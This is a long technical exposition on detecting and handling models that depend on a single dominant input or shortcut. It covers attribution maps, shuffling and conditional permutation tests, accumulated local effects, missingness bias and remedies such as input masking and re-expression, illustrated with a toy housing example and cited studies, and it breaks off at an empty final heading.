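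Researchers who knew the signal and looked at pictures containing it could use attribution maps to detect the tag and the stripes, but the maps were less effective for the blur. On pictures without the signal, which a practitioner unaware of it might inspect, the maps did not reliably distinguish the dependent networks from the normal ones. The maps could also highlight a signal that a network did not use.

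The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge whether a dog classifier was ready for use. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw attribution maps or another kind of explanation. No explanation helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only a method that tests the network's response to a named concept showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some methods, using a score designed to compare all types of explanation for finding unknown shortcuts.

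### Visible watermarks that a network never learned

The watermark discovery lacked a control, a network for which the watermark was irrelevant. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, so the watermark was unrelated to the class. The third had no watermarks.

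The team measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat.

| Training pictures | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on 50/50 | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50/50 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on the 80/20 pictures had learned to use the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 on those pictures to 0.79 on the 50/50 ones, where the watermark was uninformative. They did not depend on it completely, because a network that used only the watermark would have scored 0.80 and 0.50.

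Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to networks trained with an informative watermark, an uninformative watermark or no watermark. Using the same test pictures with and without the watermark, they divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. With the watermark present, this ratio was about 2 for all three kinds of network, and highest for those trained without watermarks. Without it, the ratio was about 1. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2–3%.

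An edge-detection filter, which has no access to any network, produced similar maps. The team repeated the experiment with reversed colour values, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels. The networks performed about equally well, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now reduced the importance of the area it covered. These two methods evidently responded to the size of the pixel values, as the formulas with a factor of xᵢ or xᵢ − bᵢ would suggest. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, which is more consistent with a response to edges. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how visible a feature is rather than on how much information it carries.

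The study tests whether attribution reveals an input's role in training. It does not show that all the importance given to an uninformative watermark is false. The networks trained without watermarks lost some accuracy when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect their output. An attribution map that highlights the watermark in such a network may partly reflect real sensitivity and still lead an analyst to report a shortcut that the network never learned.

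### Methods that follow growing reliance

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) finds that attribution can measure how much a network depends on a shortcut. Its method, OSCAR, compares the attribution maps of three networks. The first is the network under examination, such as a classifier of hair colour that may rely on gender. The second learned the same task from data in which gender and hair colour are roughly unrelated. The third predicts gender.

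OSCAR divides every test picture into regions, ranks them by importance for each network, and takes each region's median rank across the test set. It then uses a partial correlation to measure how similarly the hair classifier and the gender classifier rank the regions after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains. All three networks receive the same pictures, so a feature that scores highly only because it is easy to see should affect all three rankings, and the partial correlation should remove most of its effect.

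The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 on photographs of faces where gender matched hair colour in 99.5% of the training pictures. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 on chest X-rays with an equally strong link between a patient's sex and a lung condition. The team then raised the share of counter-examples in the training data to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, while accuracy improved for the group of people with the worst results.

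Achara and colleagues also used the maps to reduce the influence of the suspicious regions inside one of the face networks. This raised its accuracy on the worst-served group from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same values to other places in the map, accuracy averaged only 21.1%, so the method had found regions that affected the output. On the X-rays, one network gained only 4.4 percentage points and another became slightly worse.

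*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) divides each prediction of a network that uses images and text into shares for the image, the text and their interaction. A planted mark in the image raised the average image share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a planted line of text raised the text share from 41.2% to 72.9%. Flagging unusual shares caught every prediction that followed the planted mark and 73.8% of those that followed the planted text, with no false alarms. The test groups had only 10 or 15 inputs each, and the groups with a planted shortcut included only cases where the network had verifiably followed it.

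*Learn to Rank* (2026) gives an example in which an attribution map did not automatically highlight a visible mark. The researchers added a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses, and the altered classifier came to classify all sunglasses with a circle correctly. They explained its predictions with a second network, which had been trained to produce attribution maps for the original classifier. The initial map highlighted ordinary features of the object, even though the circle was in the picture. As the researchers adjusted the map using the altered classifier's derivatives, the highlighting moved to the circle.

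### Whether the tests are comparable

These positive results mostly involve much stronger shortcuts than the 80/20 watermark. If a classifier optimally combines a cue with other, independent evidence, a cue that matches the class in 80% of cases should raise or lower the difference between the class scores by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. A cue that matches in 99.5% of cases should change it by 5.3, nearly four times as much. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues tested also depended almost entirely on their shortcuts. A method could therefore detect a dominant input and still miss a shortcut that only partly determines the prediction.

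The strength of the cue is only part of the explanation. OSCAR's correlations kept changing as the share of counter-examples rose through 20%, the share used in the watermark study. Clark and colleagues also ran a second experiment with a stronger shortcut. In a data set of 30,000 photographs, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, so that altered brightness always indicated the correct class. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class, a much larger drop than for the watermark. For most methods, the importance of lightness still depended on how bright the test picture was and hardly on how the network had been trained. This measure is fairly crude, though, because every network needs differences in lightness to recognise shapes.

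How the studies use the scores probably matters more. In the watermark study, all five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been informative in training than when it had not, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance. If the scores followed normal distributions, a difference that explains 2% of the variance would let an analyst identify the kind of network roughly 56% of the time from one score, and about 92% of the time from the average of 100 independent scores. So a difference that is nearly invisible in one map can become clear over a whole test set, provided that the analyst has a balanced network for comparison.

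This kind of comparison also requires the analyst to suspect a particular cue and have labels for it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which nobody knows the relevant cues, which may vary from picture to picture. It examines the shortcuts it finds by masking parts of the input and suppressing the related features inside the network. When labels for the cue exist, an analyst can often detect the problem without attribution by measuring accuracy separately for each group. In the experiments by Achara and colleagues, poor results for the group with the lowest accuracy had already pointed to a shortcut, and the maps added information about its location in the picture.

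## Finding a dominant input by changing the inputs

Attribution maps can highlight a visible mark that a network never learned to use. A more direct test is to change the mark and see whether the prediction changes. Analysts test inputs this way by varying an input across a range of values, shuffling it between cases, replacing it with a blank, removing it and retraining the network, or editing it out of a single case. These tests can give opposite results on the same model because they measure different things.

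### Sweeping one input

In a sweep, the analyst moves one input from its lowest value to its highest, holds the others fixed, and plots the prediction. For a home with five rooms, increasing the area from 50 to 200 square metres raises model A's prediction from 150 to 600 and model B's from 262.5 to 487.5, while model C's stays at 375.

Someone who knows the subject can then check whether the curve is plausible. For example, more lightning should normally mean more rain. If a network that estimates rainfall from sensor readings predicts less rain as the lightning reading rises, that is a reason to distrust it.

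The sweep should continue beyond the training range, because tests limited to the town's homes cannot distinguish A from the earlier network that levels off at 200 square metres.

A single curve also depends on the values of the fixed inputs. In the model that takes the lower of 3 × area and 75 × rooms, the prediction stops rising at 375 if the home has five rooms, but at 600 if it has eight. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes a common version that repeats the sweep with the other inputs at low, middle and high values. A later refinement holds them at the centres of clusters of real cases, which avoids some unlikely combinations. A partial dependence plot instead averages the curves for every case in the data. Opposite effects can cancel in this average, so the separate curves are worth inspecting too.

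### Shuffling and impossible cases

Shuffling an input's values between cases removes the information that input carries. The resulting increase in the model's error measures how much the model relies on the input. This method is popular because it works on any trained model without further training.

Real inputs are correlated, so shuffling one of them can create impossible cases. Shuffling the areas in the town makes all 49 combinations of area and room count equally likely, but only seven of them exist. The other six out of seven shuffled homes are impossible, such as one of 200 square metres with two rooms. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model was never trained on such impossible cases, so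 the score partly measures how it extrapolates.

To find out how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula with ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The researchers trained linear models, random forests and networks with 20 hidden units on sets of 2,000 cases, then ranked the inputs by how much the error rose when each one was shuffled. When the inputs were independent, the ranking was correct for all three kinds of model.

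The researchers then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9 and left the formula unchanged. In the forests and networks, these two inputs now ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight, and frequently above x₉, which has a larger one. The order stayed correct in the linear models. More data only partly corrected the ranking. In a version where x₁ and x₂ had weights of 0.8, their average rank should have been fourth from the bottom, but with strong correlation it never fell below fifth from the bottom, even with 5,000 cases.

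A simpler experiment showed where the errors came from. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Near the data, the forests' predictions correctly depended little on x₂. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, their predictions partly followed x₂, because each tree bases its prediction on training cases that resemble the new case in only one of the two inputs. The problem with the networks was instead that the predictions of a hundred of them varied much more in the corners than near the data, which adds to the error after shuffling.

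Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) show in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* that a larger test set does not remove the effect for linear models. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, and a second input, x₂, adds no information but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Both inputs have a standard deviation of 1. Training on limited data might produce the model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, whose mean squared error is only 0.002 because x₂ is usually close to x₁. Shuffling x₂ raises the error to 0.02, however many test cases there are.

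This result is a false alarm for a researcher who wants to know whether x₂ helps to predict the outcome, but it is correct for someone about to use the model, because the model does use x₂ and a faulty value will do some harm. Much of the dispute about shuffling is over which of these two purposes the test should serve.

### Shuffling only what the other inputs cannot predict

Conditional shuffling is meant for the researcher. In Chamma and colleagues' procedure, a second model predicts the input being tested from all the other inputs. The analyst subtracts this prediction from the actual value, shuffles only the remainders between cases, and adds the predictions back. A four-room home therefore keeps an area typical of four-room homes. In the last example, the error stays at 0.002 when the analyst shuffles x₂ this way, so x₂ gets a score of zero.

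This is the right test for a hospital deciding whether a measurement is worth buying when it already has several others. It avoids retraining the network for every input, but requires a smaller model to predict each one.

The new cases can still fall outside the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show this with two inputs between 0 and 1 that have a correlation of 0.95. To address it, they convert each input's ranks to a normal distribution, shuffle the remainders on that scale and convert the results back, which keeps each input within its range in the data. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the original ones if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they depend on one another as normally distributed variables do.

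Even a perfect conditional shuffle can miss a dominant input. In the town, the room count predicts the area exactly, so every remainder is zero and shuffling the remainders changes nothing. Area therefore scores zero for model A, even though it is the only input A uses. Borgonovo and colleagues relate the two tests to the total Sobol index, measured as a variance instead of a share. For a perfect model with a squared loss, plain shuffling gives twice the index calculated with the inputs varied separately, and conditional shuffling gives twice the index calculated on the real data. For A and area, these values are 45,000 and 0.

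*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) points out that less extreme correlations can also produce a misleading ranking, because the total index shrinks as the correlation grows. In a linear model whose inputs all have a standard deviation of 1, an input with a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with another input would rank below an independent input with a weight of only 0.15. Hooker and Mentch accept this loss and recommend conditional tests or retraining, whereas Zhu and Apley consider underrating an important input just as serious as extrapolating.

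### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are an attempt to avoid both problems by moving each case only a short distance. The analyst divides the range of one input into intervals. Every case in an interval moves from its lower edge to its upper edge while its other inputs stay as they are:

effect of interval k = average of f(upper edge, other inputs) − f(lower edge, other inputs)

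The average effect in each interval covers only the cases in that interval. Adding these effects from the lowest interval to the highest gives a curve for the input, and the curve's variance over the data gives an importance score.

Suppose the intervals are 25 square metres wide and centred on the town's seven sizes. For a home of 100 square metres, ALE changes the area from 87.5 to 112.5 and keeps the room count at four. Each interval adds 75 to A's curve, 37.5 to B's and nothing to C's. The importance scores for area are 22,500 for A, 5,625 for B and 0 for C, so ALE identifies the dominant input even though area and room count never vary separately in the data.

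Opposite effects can cancel out when they are averaged within an interval, so Zhu and Apley propose a version that accumulates the changes along many separate paths through the data and measures the variance across all the resulting curves. When a model extrapolated well, this version ranked the inputs much as plain shuffling and Shapley values did, with far less computation. Its rankings were more reliable than theirs when the model extrapolated poorly.

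ALE does not show how a model responds to inputs far from the data. For the model that takes the lower of 3 × area and 75 × rooms, every interval adds 37.5, the same as for B. Yet B gives an absurd valuation for the home with its area in square feet, while the other model values it correctly.

### Removing an input and training again

An analyst can also delete an input from the data, train a new model and compare its error with the original model's. Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle the input before training the new model, which makes the input useless but keeps the number of inputs the same. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that both approaches agree with conditional shuffling, apart from a constant factor and small estimation errors. In their simulations, the rankings of inputs also agreed for forests and networks.

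Because the tests agree, they can all miss the importance of inputs that overlap. In the town, each input looks dispensable because the other can replace it, but a network with neither can only predict the average price, which gives a mean squared error of 22,500. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing pairs of inputs and retraining. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, but a thousand make almost 500,000, so in practice the analyst needs some idea of which inputs overlap.

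The choice of test can change how important an input appears. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values after training, but low when they shuffled them and retrained the forest, presumably because other inputs contained much of the same information.

A medical study found a similar contrast in a neural network. Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, trained a network with only 354 weights and biases to detect advanced liver scarring. Its inputs were age, platelet count, two liver enzymes called AST and ALT, and FIB-4, a standard risk score that doctors calculate from the other four:

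FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelet count × √ALT)

The team left out one input at a time and retrained the network on data from 486 patients in China. Without AST, the network's score fell from 0.75 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out any other input made practically no difference or slightly improved the score. But when the team shuffled the inputs of the finished network, AST mattered most and FIB-4 second in both the 147 patients in Malaysia and the 97 in India. The retraining and shuffling tests used different patients, so their results are not exactly comparable.

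Angelakis and colleagues take the retraining results as a sign that the network draws information from several inputs. Retraining is weak evidence for this, because each run produces a different network, but it does show that the remaining inputs can replace any one of the five. This is expected for FIB-4, since a network without it still receives the four values used to calculate it.

### When the impossible case is the one to test

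An analyst who fears a faulty input wants to know about impossible cases, so the objection to them applies only when the analyst is interested in ordinary ones. No home in the town has 1,076 square metres and four rooms, but the network receives exactly that record when the clerk uses the wrong unit. Conditional shuffling gives A, B and C the same score of zero for area, although only C values this home correctly.

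A correlation between inputs can also change without any error, as in the town where builders prefer open plans. Zhu and Apley warn that some importance scores don't reflect this risk. Suppose a model adds two inputs that each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of −0.99. The inputs nearly cancel, so the output's variance is only 0.02, and a method that divides this variance between them gives each input a score of 0.01. If the inputs later vary independently, the output's variance rises a hundredfold to 2.

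Plain shuffling breaks correlations, but it is only a rough test for faults because it uses values that already occur in the data. Shuffled areas never exceed 200 square metres, so Model A gets the same score as the network that levels off at 200, even though A's prediction for an area of 1,076 is more than five times as high.

A better test is to reproduce the fault. The analyst can multiply the area by 10.76, move a decimal point, repeat the last sensor reading or leave a field empty. If one fault affects several inputs, the test has to change them together. In the liver network, a laboratory error that doubles AST also doubles FIB-4 if software calculates the score from the recorded value. Shuffling AST alone would leave FIB-4 correct, so the estimate of harm could be badly wrong.

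The average error in such a test can be misleading. If one area in a thousand is given in square feet, A's average error is about 3.7 thousand, or 1% of the average price. But A's valuation of each affected home is almost eleven times too high, so the largest errors should be reported separately.

Networks disagree in the empty corners, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants a stable ranking of inputs. The owner of one network needs to know how that network responds there, and has to repeat the fault test after retraining it.

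### Replacing an input with a blank

Analysts often test a trained model by replacing an input with zero, a black patch, a placeholder word or an average value. The result can depend heavily on the replacement. If every home's area is replaced with the average of 125, model A predicts 375 for every home and has a mean squared error of 22,500. If the area is replaced with zero, A predicts zero for every home and the error is 163,125, more than seven times as large.

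Blanking out parts of an input can also push a classifier towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the network changed its answer to "healthy". An analyst who trusted this result would conclude that the irrelevant parts had been the evidence for the tumour.

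The researchers call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class c with and without blanks:

bias = Σ p′(c) × ln(p′(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of complete cases that the classifier assigns to class c, and p′(c) is the share after parts of the cases are blanked at random. If a classifier labels half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.37. The bias is zero if the shares don't change.

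On one set of medical images, black patches produced a bias of 0.170. Using patches in the average colour reduced it to 0.097, while using a network design that can ignore missing patches reduced it only to 0.150. For decision-tree models on two tabular data sets, built-in support for missing values made the bias worse.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its class scores z:

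corrected scores = Wz + b

The matrix W and the constants b are chosen so that the corrected answer for a blanked case matches the network's original answer for the complete case as often as possible. On the same images, this lowered the bias to 0.009. The method requires access to the class scores and can overfit when there are many classes.

MCal makes blanked-out inputs more useful for explaining ordinary predictions, but it is less suitable for testing how a network responds to faults. If a scanner fails and part of an image arrives black, the doctor will see the uncorrected network's answer unless the system in use also includes MCal.

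### Editing out one cue

Shuffling and blanking are imprecise tests for text because deleting a word may change the meaning of the whole sentence. A counterfactual edit removes only the suspected cue and keeps the correct answer the same. If the prediction changes, the model was probably relying on that cue.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this test for classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model examined 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks a text for it. The method kept the patterns that reliably went with one label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. For instance, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

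Such an association does not show that a classifier uses the pattern. The pipeline next tested the classifier on examples where the pattern was present but the usual label was wrong. If the classifier chose that label unusually often, a language model rewrote examples without the pattern. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the relationship between the sentences had not changed. The researchers counted a pattern as used if removing it significantly lowered the average probability of its usual label, by more than 3 percentage points.

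Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The classifier BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each. Neither classifier used the pattern in which "always" or "every" appears in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it was one of the strongest and multiplied the odds of a contradiction by 10.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Words such as "wonderful" are a legitimate part of this task, and the pipeline confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. However, the test could have missed a real dependence on these words. An edit that removes one positive word but keeps the review positive leaves the others in place, so its effect is likely to be small even if the classifier depends entirely on such words. Conditional shuffling has the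 same weakness when another input contains the same information.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, six changed the correct label. Even a classifier with no shortcut should change its answer for those six, which could lower the average probability by up to 6 percentage points, twice the threshold. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed. When several patterns occurred together, the pipeline removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. The method also misses any cue that a short program can't recognise, such as topic or style.

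### A protocol for models A, B and C

An analyst who combines these tests can start with the one that takes the least work and use each result to choose the next. The sequence below would work for a network whose formula nobody can read, and the results from the town's models are examples of what to expect.

1. **Summarise.** Average the derivatives or attribution scores over many ordinary cases, and list the inputs that are strongly correlated.
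2. **Sweep.** Move each important input through its range and on to the values that a plausible fault would produce.
3. **Break the correlation.** Shuffle each correlated input alone, then shuffle the whole group together so that its members still match one another.
4. **Remove and retrain.** Leave out each input in turn, then the whole group.

Where a cell has two values, the first is for area and the second for rooms. The values in steps 3 and 4 are increases in mean squared error.

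| Step | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Derivative × standard deviation | 150; 0 | 75; 75 | 0; 150 |
| 2. Area from 50 to 200, with five rooms | 150 to 600 | 262.5 to 487.5 | 375 throughout |
| 2. Area of 1,076, with five rooms | 3,228 | 1,801.5 | 375 |
| 2. Rooms from 2 to 8, with an area of 125 | 375 throughout | 262.5 to 487.5 | 150 to 600 |
| 2. 40 rooms, with an area of 125 | 375 | 1,687.5 | 3,000 |
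| 3. Shuffle one input | 45,000; 0 | 11,250; 11,250 | 0; 45,000 |
| 3. Shuffle both together | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 4. Retrain without one input | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| 4. Retrain without both | 22,500 | 22,500 | 22,500 |

The summary suggests that area dominates model A, rooms dominate model C, and neither dominates model B. It can't show what happens outside the training range, but the sweep shows that none of the three models limits its response to a large error in an input it uses.

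Shuffling one input at a time confirms the difference between the models. If the scores for single inputs are small but the score for the group is large, as in B, the model depends on several inputs that normally agree.

Retraining gives identical results for A, B and C because it discards the finished model and tests only the data. It shows the owner of A that the room count contains enough information to replace the floor area or to check it. Before relying on the room count, though, the owner needs to know whether it would still match the floor area in the next town.

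## When to keep, limit or remove a dominant input

Evidence that one input dominates a network is not enough reason to distrust the network. The argument for distrust has three premises: the input's link to the outcome may break, the network would then have no other input to rely on, and ordinary testing will not reveal the danger in advance. The third premise is largely right, but the first two have important exceptions.

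### Links that do not break

A hospital's metal token predicts pneumonia only where that hospital has more pneumonia than others. A physical law has no such local condition. By Kepler's third law, the time a planet takes to orbit its star is proportional to

distance^1.5 / (star's mass)^0.5

Known planets' distances from their stars vary much more than the masses of those stars, so distance should dominate any good prediction of a planet's orbital period.

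Aguilar and colleagues tested this on data from NASA's Exoplanet Archive. They fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of distance and mass had an average error of 3.8% on the distant planets. Its exponent for distance was 1.493, almost exactly the 1.5 in the law. (Astronomers often calculate a planet's distance from its period with this same law, so the fit is a test of extrapolation more than a discovery.)

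A neural network that received the original distances and masses had an error of 6.9% on planets like those in its training data and 79.0% on the distant ones. With logarithms as inputs, its error on the distant planets was still 60.9%. The relationship between distance and period was the same for all the planets, so a network can make large errors even when the relationship is stable, if it extrapolates with the wrong curve.

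### Whether more inputs provide a fallback

Although Model C has no backup input, it is the only one of the town's three models that correctly values the home with the mistyped data. Model B also uses the correct room count, but its valuation is still absurd.

Using more inputs also creates more opportunities for error. If each input independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, a model that averages estimates from ten inputs receives at least one faulty value in 9.6% of cases, compared with 1% for a model with one input. When the faults are as large as entering an area in square feet instead of square metres, the ten-input model's errors are much smaller, but they are more frequent and harder to notice.

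The argument against relying on one input is stronger when that input is missing. If the area field is empty, model A cannot value the home, even though the room count would have been enough.

### What ordinary tests miss

Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks to predict the sine of x from values between −π and π. One received x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% within that range, so the ordinary test showed no difference between them. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9%, while the second's was still 0.3%. The second network's task was easy because one of its inputs was the answer.

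A test within the training range can even make the wrong model look better. In another experiment, the outcome repeated at regular intervals along several inputs, and the researchers gave one network transformed inputs that repeated at a rate 10% too slow. Within the training range, its error was 0.004, half that of a network with the correct rate. Outside that range, its error was 0.258, about 30 times the other network's.

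Their theorem about indistinguishable laws is narrower in scope than these experiments. It rules out a reliable test only when noise hides the difference between the two laws. If two price formulas typically differ by 1 thousand and the noise in prices is 100 thousand, no test on 2,500 sales can be right more than 60% of the time under both formulas. With 250,000 sales, the limit rises to 99%, which hardly restricts a test. The sine experiment had no noise, so the theorem does not apply to it.

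Ordinary testing sometimes worked. In 300 trials with a sine curve, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four ways of presenting x to a model. They selected the correct one in 244 trials (81.3%) and a polynomial in the other 56. When they tested on data just beyond the training range instead, they selected the correct one every time.

The strip of data for such a test has to be wide enough that two candidate laws differ at least as much there as they do inside the training range. If they typically differ by ε inside the range and move apart at a rate r beyond it, a width of √3 × ε / r guarantees this. For formulas that differ by 5 thousand and diverge by 0.5 thousand per square metre, the width is about 17 square metres. An analyst in the town could therefore train a network on homes up to 150 square metres and test it on the larger ones. This would show whether the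 network's predictions stay correct up to 200 square metres, but it couldn't distinguish A from C, which agree on every home in town.

Ordinary tests can fail to reveal shortcuts in the same way. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network on pictures of a small square against a plain background. The square's brightness determined the class, but the background's brightness matched it in 98% of the pictures. The network scored 97.5% on 200 validation pictures of the same kind, but 51.1% on pictures where the background was uninformative.

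The validation set did contain evidence of the failure. When Delzer and Bender divided it into four groups by class and background, the average of the groups' accuracies was only 49.7%. But all of that evidence came from four of the 200 pictures, and finding them required someone to suspect that the background mattered and label it.

### Conditions for keeping a dominant input

Dependence on one input is acceptable if the input has a stable link to the outcome and is measured reliably, the range in which the model works is known, and the system raises an alarm when the input falls outside that range.

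The link between the input and the output has to remain stable when the model is in use. The dashboard brake light is a perfectly reliable input while a person drives, but it becomes useless when the network takes over the driving. Floor area in the town meets this condition because buyers continue to pay for it whatever the model predicts, but it fails the second condition because the clerk sometimes enters it in the wrong unit.

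The known range has to come from tests or theory. For the planets, the straight-line fit remained valid well beyond the training range because the law holds there too. The neural network was trained on the same range, but there was no such justification for using the network outside it.

An alarm can use inputs that the model ignores. In the town, area divided by rooms is always 25. The mistyped home gives 1,076 / 4 = 269, which is clearly wrong. If the clerk types 200 for a home of 50 square metres with two rooms, 200 is within the training range, but the ratio is 100, so the alarm still sounds. It would also sound for a valid open-plan home of 100 square metres with three rooms, whose ratio is 33.

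A single dominant input can make it easier to monitor for unusual input values. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever any input the model uses lies outside the central 99% of its training values. With one input, the alarm sounds in 1% of ordinary cases, but with 100 independent inputs it sounds in 63% of them, and people will probably begin to ignore it. The owner still needs to check which input dominates after every retraining, because equally accurate networks can depend on different inputs.

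### Removing or masking inputs

If an input fails these conditions, the simplest remedy is to remove it. Researchers stabilised a climate simulation by removing the upper-level humidity and temperature inputs that had caused it to crash, but they had to identify those inputs by hand.

PCMasking automates the choice. Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*, developed it for networks that estimate the effects of storms and other small-scale processes. Training has two stages. In the first, the network receives all d inputs, and the loss includes a penalty on the weights of its first layer:

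loss = mean squared error + λ × (sum of absolute first-layer weights) / d²

The penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they reduce the error enough to offset the penalty on their size. The method then scores each input by the overall size of the weights connecting it to the network. Inputs that score below a threshold get a mask of 0, and the rest get a mask of 1. In the second stage, the network continues training on the remaining inputs. The team tried 20 thresholds for each network and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

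In one study, researchers trained 65 networks, one for each output, on 94 inputs from a simulated ocean-covered planet. Ordinary networks used temperatures in the stratosphere to predict heating far below, a connection that conflicts with what is known about storms. The masked networks, in which some inputs were blocked, dropped these connections and predicted about as accurately as the ordinary ones. The masked networks also used no inputs to predict moistening in the stratosphere, where the air is too dry for storms to change much.

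Kühbacher and colleagues confirmed the change with Shapley values, but a masked input automatically has a Shapley value of zero. Stronger evidence is that the inputs the method kept make physical sense. When the team repeated the training in a climate 4 degrees warmer, the inputs kept for moistening shifted to higher altitudes, as expected if storms reach higher in warmer air. A mask from one climate may therefore omit inputs that matter in another.

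The method needs about a third as much computation as an earlier one that searched explicitly for causes. Each network still takes 45 minutes for the first stage and 40 minutes for each threshold, so 65 networks would need about 900 hours on one graphics processor. The team tested the networks only on stored data, so it is unknown whether masking prevents crashes. The team also cites earlier work that found no close connection between non-causal correlations and instability in such simulations.

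A penalty on weights selects inputs that help prediction, whether or not they are causes. In the town, once an analyst divides each input by its standard deviation, a linear model fits perfectly whenever its two weights add up to 150. Every split of that total into two non-negative weights has the same penalty, so the penalty gives no reason to keep area rather than rooms.

### Re-expressing an input

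Sometimes an input contains useful information but its values will leave the training range. Changing how it is expressed can keep the values familiar.

Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, or roughly 30% more after 4 degrees. A network that receives the absolute amount of vapour will therefore receive values above its training range. Relative humidity, the amount as a share of the maximum the air can hold, changes much less. If it stays at 75%, air with 15 grams of vapour per kilogram would hold nearly 20 grams after the same warming, but a network that receives relative humidity would still receive 75%.

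In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025), Germain, Balogh and colleagues compared absolute and relative humidity as inputs in a global atmospheric model. They trained networks on one simulated year of the present climate to replace the model's formula for deep storm clouds, then ran them for five years with the sea surface 4 degrees warmer. With absolute humidity, the typical error in rainfall rose from 0.651 millimetres per day in the present climate to 0.976 in the warmer one. With relative humidity, the error in the warmer climate was 0.845, so changing the input avoided about 40% of the increase.

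Using relative humidity also reduced the error in outgoing heat radiation, from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre, but increased the error in reflected sunlight. Other inputs, such as temperature, still went outside their training range. The choice of input affected the simulations' accuracy, but all of them remained stable. Germain and colleagues did not test whether humidity dominated the networks, but the remedy would work the same way if it did.

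They also tried widening the training range. Networks trained on the warmer climate did better in the present climate than networks trained on the present climate did in the warmer one. A likely reason is that air outside the tropics in a warm climate resembles tropical air today.

Re-expression can help with images too. Hospitals stain tissue samples in slightly different colours. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in samples from three hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.998 on new samples from those hospitals but 0.754 on samples from another hospital. Converting every image to the stain colours of one training image raised the score at the new hospital to 0.984, while an arbitrary change of colours lowered it to 0.631.

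This remedy requires knowing the right transformation. In a test with four interacting inputs, the network had errors of 0.503 to 0.599 when the correct transformation was applied to only some of them, higher than the 0.353 it had with no transformation.

### Clipping values and refusing to predict

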